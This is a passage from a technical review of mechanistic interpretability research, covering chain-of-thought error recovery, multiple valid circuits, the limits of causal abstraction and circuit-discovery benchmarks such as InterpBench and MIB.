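| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model was more likely to follow a mistake on tasks it found harder, which fits the finding that reasoning on easy questions is often performative. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty and less than 1% to the type of mistake. But the type seems to matter more on some tasks. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, while misleading statements did so in at most 24.2% of cases on that task and the other two computational tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

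A model can also recover from an error in its written reasoning without correcting it there. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of the reasoning. In one case, a DeepSeek-R1 model carried the error through its reasoning and concluded $20, then gave the correct final answer, $18. On school maths problems, three models of this family recovered in a similar way 55% to 78% of the time, and corrected the error in the text less than 6% of the time.

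Phan and colleagues think that the models detect the error internally. The simplest alternative explanation is that they ignore the reasoning and solve the problem again while writing the final answer. The same pattern appeared when the researchers hid the question, which is evidence against this explanation, although a chain of thought often repeats enough of the question for the model to solve it. The models also recovered much less often when no errors had been inserted. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of the original school maths problems, and gave the right final answer to only about one in nine of these.

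A model may not use the information its activations contain about its errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect chains of reasoning. It achieved an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it ranked a correct chain above an incorrect one 95% of the time. But the models' ratings of their own confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for incorrect chains and 4.87 for correct ones. Four attempts to use the signal to fix errors, including steering and activation patching, failed. The probe already reached 0.79 at the first step, before the models had much chance to make a mistake, so it may partly detect how hard the question is.

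Phan and colleagues had more success with steering. They subtracted the average activations in normal runs from those in runs where the model silently recovered, and found that adding the difference improved error detection. This shows that the difference can influence checking, but not that the models normally rely on it when they check their work.

### How a model checks and revises its text

Self-checking is easier to trace when the text follows a fixed format. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model wrote out attempts and marked each "not 28" until it reached 40 × 14 / 20, which it marked "this works".

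The model appears to check an attempt by looking for its result in the prompt. When the result matches the target, certain attention heads attend back to the target, much as the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small attend to a repeated name. Their output activates later neurons that promote words such as "success". Lee and colleagues found 33 such heads, and switching off as few as three stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. Switching off the neurons lowered its confidence but didn't change what it wrote. Switching off other small sets of heads had the same effect as switching off the three, so the three are an important part of the mechanism rather than a complete circuit. Most reasoning problems don't state the target in advance, so they would need a different kind of check.

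Researchers have found a trigger for backtracking, where a model changes course in its reasoning, but not the whole procedure. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model built from it. They ran the original model on reasoning texts, averaged its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the text changed course, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more often, but adding it to the original model's activations had no such effect.

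The direction did not simply raise the logit of "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that the reasoning model learned to use as a cue to backtrack. But it was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues conclude they have found only one of several components involved in backtracking.

Some models revise their answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal steps instead of text. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model switched to the correct answer about half the time.

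## Can different algorithms fit the same evidence?

More than one circuit in the same model can pass the usual tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Researchers usually stop searching once they find one, so they rarely learn how many others exist. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

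### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The networks learned simple logical functions such as exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". If both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1, while "A without B" and "B without A" are both 0. The two formulas count as different algorithms because their intermediate results differ.

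Méloux and colleagues studied one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible part of it as a separate network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

The same activations can fit two different algorithms, depending on the threshold above which we count a neuron as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we set the threshold at 0.3, and "A and B" if we set it at 0.7.

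Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for where the network could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They tried two formulas for XOR. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network, so even the test that swaps intermediate results failed to single out one algorithm.

Larger networks had many more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only the sparser circuits.

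Language models differ from these networks in ways that might reduce the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. Networks that learned several logical functions at once also had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being significant after four functions. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

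Some of these explanations also contradict each other less than the counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places in a network as two incompatible explanations, but the network may compute the same thing twice.

### Two circuits for one choice of name

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits in GPT-2 small that perform the same task, choosing "Mary" over the repeated name "John". They found one with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both choose the right name every time, but they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them.

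To find the second circuit, they repeated the DiscoGP search with an extra penalty for reusing edges from the first:

L_new = L + λ · (1/|E|) Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e)

L is the original objective, R is the set of edges in the first circuit, and |E| is the number of edges in the whole model. σ(l_e) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the search favours keeping edge e. Without the repulsion term, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that shared 18.5% of their combined edges. With it, pairs of circuits for eight other sets of prompts shared 5% to 11% of their combined edges, and their accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%.

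The 4.1% overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The circuits share 64.2% of their components, so they differ mainly in how the components are connected.

In 20 searches with the repulsion term, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy. The circuits therefore share much of what matters for the task despite having few edges in common, although Chen and colleagues conclude that they do not converge on a common core.

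Another reason to doubt that the first two circuits are independent mechanisms is that removing the first lowers the model's accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges stay in place. If the second circuit could do the task without the first in an otherwise intact model, removing the first should have lowered accuracy only slightly. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

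### Three edges that almost solve the task

Chen and colleagues then reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a single path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. On its own, this path selects the right name 86.7% of the time.

The paper argues that even these edges are not indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, worse than guessing. This is puzzling because the edges form one chain, so removing any one should already break it.

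When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search at once, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full set of sentences. They did find small, accurate circuits without the three edges when they separated sentences that mention Mary first from those that mention John first. The claim that nothing is essential therefore depends partly on whether the two kinds of sentences count as one task.

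Other evidence suggests that one task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of task variants, such as active and passive sentences. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. In all three models tested, there were pairs of variants of the name task for which neither circuit worked on the other variant's sentences.

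### Why there might be many circuits

Chen and colleagues explain their results with a counting argument. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, a circuit's effect is the sum of what its edges add. There are far more possible circuits than noticeably different sums, so some circuits must have almost the same effect.

Suppose a model has 100 edges and we consider the roughly 17 trillion circuits that contain exactly 10 of them. If we measure 10 output values and can distinguish 20 levels of each, there are about 10 trillion possible results, so at least two circuits must produce the same result. If we measure 11 output values, there are about 205 trillion possible results, and two circuits no longer have to match. Testing on more prompts therefore weakens this counting argument, but many circuits could still match.

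The proof also simplifies the model by leaving out its rescaling steps and treating the effects of edges as approximately linear. The counting shows only that two circuits can agree with each other, and the proof assumes that they also agree with the full model.

### Did the search find these circuits or create them?

A search that switches thousands of edges on or off has a great deal of freedom. It might assemble a working solution from parts that the intact model uses for something else. Chen and colleagues' comparisons for the name task give some idea of how much the method matters:

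| Search method | Removed edges carry | Search preserves | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | values from another prompt | all output probabilities | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| ACDC | zeros | all output probabilities | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning | values from another prompt | all output probabilities | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning | values from another prompt | only the right choice | 35 | 644 | 5% |

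Zero ablation makes a large difference for ACDC, whose circuits also grew from 353 to 2,195 edges on average. This is probably because zeros, unlike values from another prompt, carry none of the original information. But zero ablation is not the only cause, since Edge Pruning found equally dissimilar circuits without zero ablation when the search had to preserve only the choice of name. Requiring a circuit to match all of the model's output probabilities ruled out many of the alternatives.

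The three-edge circuit seems to be a solution that the intact model doesn't use. Its attention head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues had classified as negative name movers, which lower the logit of any name they attend to. The circuit keeps only the edge that supplies this head's values. With its other inputs set to zero, the head can't distinguish between positions, so it spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. If each mention of a name lowers its score by 1, "John" drops by 2 and "Mary" by 1, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score. This would explain how three edges can do so well, but in the intact model the head attends selectively.

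*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. In one of its studies, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, which is another reason to be cautious about ablation. Alternative sets of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. High-confidence answers may therefore be a better place to look for a single explanation.

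### Different edges, same mechanism

Two circuits can also have different edges but run the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task, in which the model has to predict D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They divided the vocabulary into four groups by word frequency and ran ACDC on each group and on a mixture. Three runs per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

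Most of the variation that made the circuits look specialised came from repeating the search with new samples. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for words of the same frequency shared only 38.5% of their combined edges, while two circuits for words of different frequency shared 36.6% on average.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found for only one group of words specifically helped that group. When they added these edges to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on other groups rose by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the group for which the search had selected them. The group-specific edges achieved nothing on their own, while edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

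These tests might have been too weak to detect a difference. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. The same tests detected the difference in six models that demonstrably used different components for the two rules.

Most of the familiar copying mechanism, previous-token heads followed by induction heads, appeared in all conditions, so the algorithm can be much more stable than the list of edges. But the study covers narrow tasks and can't detect differences between features within a component. It also doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' circuits share an algorithm, since those come from a search designed to avoid edges already found.

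The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this variation. Many keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search had rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

To test an algorithm by causal abstraction, researchers choose a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the same task.

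Let φ be a reversible map that rearranges an activation vector so that one group of entries, the slot, holds the variable of interest. A swap between a base input b and a source input s is then

h_new = φ⁻¹(slot from φ(h(s)), all other entries from φ(h(b))).

Distributed alignment search uses this procedure with a linear φ. In the earlier example, the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 5 + 1 + 7. An algorithm that first adds the first two numbers should answer 10 after the swap, because it adds 6 from the source to 4 from the base.

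Now suppose the network never computes that sum. Its activations still differ between inputs, so a complex enough φ can identify the input from the activations and put 6, the sum of 5 and 1, into the slot. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can translate 6 and 4 into any activation vector that makes the network output 10. The test then gives the predicted result even though the map, rather than the network, did the addition.

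The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, although the second and third can fail in some settings. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from a limited number of examples.

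In their experiments, however, such maps were often learnable. They tested an algorithm for the name task that first determines the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, it reached nearly 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random parameters, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. An eight-layer map fit the algorithm to the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, but a linear map fit it only approximately, and only once the model was fully trained.

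The non-linear maps did not make every algorithm fit. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, an algorithm that only copied the first input stayed at about 50%, apparently because the map was still too simple. More importantly, the maps for the name task failed on test sentences with names that were not in their training data. They had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the model's variable.

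Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the model represents the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, as they do with flexible probes. The study offers no general rule for making that trade-off.

### A direction the model doesn't use

Linear maps can also give misleading evidence. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping activations along a direction can change a model's output as predicted even when the model doesn't normally carry the information along that direction.

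Consider a made-up network that has to report a property f, which is either 1 or −1. It computes

y = p + 2h₂.

On every normal input, p = f and h₂ = 0. Another neuron, h₁, also equals f, but no other part of the network uses it. The network therefore gets its answer entirely from p.

Suppose a researcher studies only h₁ and h₂. Their values are (−1, 0) for a base input with f = −1 and (1, 0) for a source input with f = 1. Replacing the base component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with the source component changes the base activations to (0, 1). The output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, as it would if the direction carried f.

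The swap works because it moves part of the difference between the inputs from h₁, which has no effect on the output, into h₂, which is normally inactive but can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant parallel pathway. Swapping h₁ or h₂ separately would not have changed the output. Distributed alignment search is vulnerable to this illusion because it looks for any direction that produces the predicted change.

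Makelov and colleagues do not reject swaps along directions, but they call for more evidence that the model really uses the direction. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues responded in 2024, arguing in part, according to Méloux and colleagues, that explanations found by distributed alignment search still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. This is a good defence if the goal is control, since the direction in the example does give reliable control over y. But someone who wanted to know how the network computes y would still have the wrong answer.

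### Components that compensate for damage

Ablation can be misleading because the rest of the model may react to it, as the backup name movers do in the name task. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a similar response, which they named the hydra effect, in which removing an important attention head or layer leads others to contribute more.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and backup heads add 2 more than usual when researchers remove it. The logit difference falls by only 1, so the ablation makes the head look a third as important as it is. A faithful circuit can also include the backup heads, even though they contribute little on a normal run.

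Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are different because they are all active during normal operation. Their main tests don't establish this. Running a circuit with all edges outside it set to zero shows that the circuit can do the task, but not that the intact model relies on it.

Another model, Llama 2 7B, provides more direct evidence of active alternatives. Dutta and others, cited by Makou and colleagues, found that several pathways in the model write the answer into the residual stream at the same time. Each gathers information from a different part of the text, such as the question or the written reasoning. A minimal circuit could leave out some of these pathways.

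### What researchers can do about it

One response is to accept several valid descriptions. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe motion differently but give identical predictions. If a researcher wants only to predict or steer a model, having two circuits that work equally well is not much of a problem. This response is less satisfactory for a claim that a model carries a digit or plans a rhyme, because the rival descriptions then conflict over what happens inside the model. Accepting several descriptions also doesn't justify a map that fails when the names change.

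Researchers can address other objections by restricting which explanations they allow. Allowing only linear maps greatly reduces the danger that Sutter and colleagues identified, because a linear map is too simple to compute most algorithms itself. It doesn't prevent the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, which needs only one direction. Researchers could also choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained after selecting for simplicity.

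Testing predictions on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training examples. More detailed predictions can also help. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same answers to modular sums, but their predicted logits differ. New inputs help little with XOR, which has only four possible inputs. They also don't expose a dormant pathway that responds the same way every time, as in the example above, where the swap would work for every pair of inputs.

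Requiring an explanation to account for the whole network helps with that problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which every part of the network's state has a place in the explanation and researchers must justify anything they leave out. The researcher in the example would then have to consider p. This standard would be extremely hard to meet for a language model, since most circuits leave out the great majority of the model's connections.

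Better units of analysis might remove some of the ambiguity. If a component does several jobs, finding it in a circuit reveals little about which job matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs with circuits made of single neurons, across six tasks and five models. Circuits of whole components were consistent within a task, but removing one task's circuit harmed performance on another task about as much as removing that other task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent.

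Learned features might combine the advantages of both, but they can change with the random seed used in training, which Barez and colleagues list among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. Makou and colleagues say it is an open question whether circuits built from features are any more unique than circuits built from edges. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the feature training and the circuit search, then checking whether the resulting explanations predict the same effects from changing an intermediate result.

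## Do the findings hold on new inputs, in other models and against known programs?

When several circuits fit a language model equally well, researchers can't look up the right one, because nobody wrote the model's program. They can instead build a transformer that runs a program they chose and check whether their methods find that program.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match the operations of a transformer. Its variables are sequences with one value per token. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP does. A select operation marks which positions each position reads from, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Together, these two operations model an attention head.

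For example, this program computes what share of the letters so far are "x":

| Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementwise: write 1 for "x", 0 otherwise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Select: positions to read | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Aggregate: average the values there | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. The compiler converts each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, then arranges them in layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others. In the compiled "x" program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks for "x" and one holds the answer.

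A compiled transformer can also sort a list such as 30, 10, 20. For each number, an attention head and an MLP count how many others are smaller, which gives 2, 0 and 1. A second head uses these counts to move each number to its place. Equal numbers would get the same place, so the version for lists with duplicates first adds a tiny amount, based on position, to each number.

Compiled models are useful for testing because their algorithm is known, but they differ from trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and none of its features share dimensions. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled models also often have more layers than they need. A search method could therefore work well on compiled models and fail on trained ones.

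In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the test more realistic by training transformers to carry out known programs. During training, they replaced an intermediate result in the program with its value from another input, did the same to the activation of the component assigned to hold that result, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the program's.

This penalty alone can leave other components involved. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network computes

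y = h + a + b,

where the assigned component h holds 3x + 2, while a holds x and b holds −x. Swapping h always gives the predicted output, because a and b cancel out. But swapping only a would change the output, even though a has no role in the program. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for any change in the output when they swap a component outside the program.

Their collection contains 86 transformers, of which 85 run short programs and one runs a simplified version of GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name. The weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. However, each model performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Training also ensures that the other components are irrelevant, but only on the kinds of input the task uses.

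### How well do searches find the planted circuit?

Gupta and colleagues compared several search methods on 16 of these models. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, did better than a method that masks whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly.

Yin and colleagues later used the same 16 models and the name model to count the edges each method missed or wrongly included in its circuits. The average was 2.98 errors for EAP-IG, 3.16 for their own regression method, CircuitLasso, and 3.61 for EAP. Missed edges made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors.

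*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also tested search methods on a transformer with a planted name circuit. Each method was scored on how often it ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81, and the other EAP and EAP-IG versions scored 0.71 to 0.78. Patching every edge exactly, which EAP is meant to approximate, scored only 0.28.

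Exact patching may have done badly because the researchers ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. It also tests each edge separately, which can miss effects that several edges have together. On the name task in the real GPT-2 small, exact patching found circuits that matched the model's behaviour about as well as the circuits found by any other method. Good faithfulness scores on a real model therefore don't guarantee that a method identifies the right edges.

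### A common benchmark

The planted circuit is one part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues created to compare methods on the same models and prompts. The other tasks, which use pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, are choosing a name, doing two-digit arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and answering school science questions from the ARC dataset.

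The benchmark scores each search method on circuits of many sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, the two scores are

performance = ∫ f(k) dk

distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. Suppose f is 1.5 for half of the sizes and 0.5 for the other half. The performance score is 1, but the distance is 0.5 because none of the circuits matches the model. Distance is therefore the better score for explaining a model's algorithm. The table shows it for Llama-3.1-8B, where lower is better.

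| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Colours | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP, matched prompts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The methods do much better than chance. The fit is closest on tasks involving names and arithmetic, which researchers have studied for years, and worst on the difficult science questions. Circuits made of whole components score badly, partly because including a component counts as including all of its outgoing edges.

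*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition on this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight circuit-search methods. The most successful ideas were averaging the scores of several methods and discarding edges that helped on some samples of prompts but hurt on others. On GPT-2 small's name task, averaging raised the performance score to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A score this far above 1 means that many of the circuits give the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does.

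No method was clearly best, and some did not transfer well. A method that traces whole paths had a distance of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in a small Qwen model. The method that discards unstable edges did well on most tasks but scored 0.45 on colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Does the benchmark find a carry?

MIB also tests whether researchers can locate an intermediate result. In one test, the hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The base sum, 17 + 25, has a carry, and the source sum, 30 + 47, does not. If researchers replace the base sum's carry value with the source sum's, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

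Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best baseline method on most tasks, was 65% accurate on the carry in the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 54% accurate on average across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, no method did better than chance. The one new method that researchers tested on the carry in the competition also reached 65%. These results fit the evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds positions on circles without carrying, although Mueller and colleagues point out that a carry could be present in a form that linear methods can't find.

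Other intermediate results were easier to locate. On the colour questions, DAS could swap the position of the right answer with 91% accuracy in the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 73% for single entries of the activation vector and 65% for SAE features. For GPT-2 small's name task, Mueller and colleagues examined the four S-inhibition heads, which carry both the repeated name and its position. When they limited each head to one signal, the best match assigned the position to three heads and the name to the fourth, but looking for directions within the heads worked better.

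In the competition, non-linear versions of DAS improved some results. For example, they raised average accuracy at swapping a city's country in Llama-3.1-8B from 58% to 70%. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible non-linear map can compute a variable that the model doesn't use. Arad and colleagues therefore call for more controls before anyone treats these gains as evidence of better explanations.

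### Looking again for the greater-than circuit

Researchers can also check a method by testing whether it finds a mechanism that others have already found. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. They found MLP neurons that together lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

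In 2025, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether cross-layer transcoders would reveal the same mechanism. The researchers trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt. They selected the features that most strongly influenced the ten most likely answers, then varied the starting year in the prompt and calculated how much each feature directly promoted or suppressed every possible answer.

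The results only partly matched. Many features promoted large numbers, and the passages that activated them most often came just before a larger number. But the feature with the strongest influence on the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year. It could promote 62 even after 90, whereas the neurons in the original study had adjusted to the starting year. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11, which looks more like a stored special case than a comparison.

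Some influential features had no obvious connection to the task. One promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones and also fired on the "and" in "pros and cons", so the researchers think it may represent opposites in general.

Goodfire suggests that choosing features from a single prompt may have let in irrelevant ones. The calculation also treats each feature separately, although features interact in the model. The researchers did not suppress features to see whether the answer changed, so we can't tell whether the transcoder distorted the mechanism or found parts of it that the first study had missed.

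### How much does a score depend on the test?

The prompts that supply the replacement activations partly determine what a circuit has to do to pass a test. Mueller and colleagues, who credit this point to Miller and colleagues (2024), give an example from the name task. If the replacement prompt contains a random new name, a circuit only has to give "Mary" a higher logit than a name that isn't in the original sentence. A circuit that raised the logits of both "Mary" and "John" would pass, even though it couldn't distinguish between them.

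Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on seemingly minor details of how researchers ablate the rest of the model. The choice of ablation also affects which circuit a search finds. For the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP circuits had a distance of 0.03 when the search used matched prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations, even though both were evaluated the same way.

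Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical hypothesis tests of whether it preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits that someone had built into a model met the requirements, which suggests that the tests were not impossibly strict. Those discovered in trained transformers met them only to varying degrees.

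MIB addresses part of this problem by fixing the replacement prompts and averaging over circuit sizes, so that researchers can't choose the settings that favour their own method. However, a different set of prompts could still produce a different ranking. Barez and colleagues have since proposed an evaluation framework with five dimensions, and say that the field's standards are still evolving.

### Does the name circuit work on different sentences?

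The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small can't choose between two names that are both repeated, so the model should be wrong about half the time on such sentences. They measured an error rate of only 23%, which suggests that the model has some other way to tell the names apart.

Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on altered sentences like these. The circuit worked surprisingly well, even where the proposed algorithm should fail. The model reused all of the circuit's components and added only some input connections, so in this case the list of components generalised better than the explanation of what they do.

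Circuits don't always transfer this well between variants of a task, although some arithmetic neurons matter for a sum whether it is written in symbols, words or code. MIB's final test of the name task uses names and objects that don't appear in the training prompts, which is a much smaller change than a new sentence structure.

### Other tasks and larger models

Merullo and colleagues (2023) found that a larger GPT-2 model also has the name circuit, and that it reuses most of the circuit when a prompt lists several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads. When the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This intervention is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap, because it shows that the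 shared heads can do the same job in both tasks.

Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and others (2024) tracked several circuits as models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained. Models of different sizes acquired the abilities these circuits support, and the types of attention heads involved, after similar amounts of training text. The heads that filled a role sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. This is evidence that different models learn the same algorithms, but only for simple tasks and fairly small models.

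### Retraining a model to fill in blanks

Changing the training objective is a harder test of whether mechanisms persist. Masked diffusion models start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two ordinary 7-billion-parameter models with masked diffusion models that other researchers had made from them.

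They chose two tasks that a model can solve from earlier text, the name and greater-than tasks, and two that also depend on later text or an overall goal. One of these, Countdown, asks for a calculation that combines given numbers into a target. The other asks for a missing phrase in the middle of a text. To check this division, they measured how much the rest of the text reduces a diffusion model's uncertainty H about a token:

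ΔH = H(token | earlier text) − H(token | all other text).

ΔH was positive for Countdown and the missing phrases but not for the other two tasks.

For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 edges with the largest EAP-IG scores. For each pair of models, the table shows the share of edges kept for either model that were kept for both. It also shows the average layer of the components, weighted by their scores.

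| Task | Pair | Shared edges | Layer before | Layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 19.3% | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 8.8% | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 29.0% | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 5.4% | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.8% | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 3.2% | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Missing phrases | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 22.5% | 13.7 | 3.8 |
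| | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 1.8% | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining mostly preserves the old pathways on the first two tasks and reorganises them on the other two, Countdown and the missing phrases. The shift to earlier layers is stronger evidence for this than the shared edges are. On those last two tasks, the average layer fell by about 9 to 12 in both pairs, and the drop hardly changed when the researchers resampled the prompts. But the Qwen pair shared more edges on missing phrases than on names, and the LLaMA pair shared few edges on any task. Low overlap is also weak evidence of a new mechanism, because even two searches of the same model can find quite different edges.

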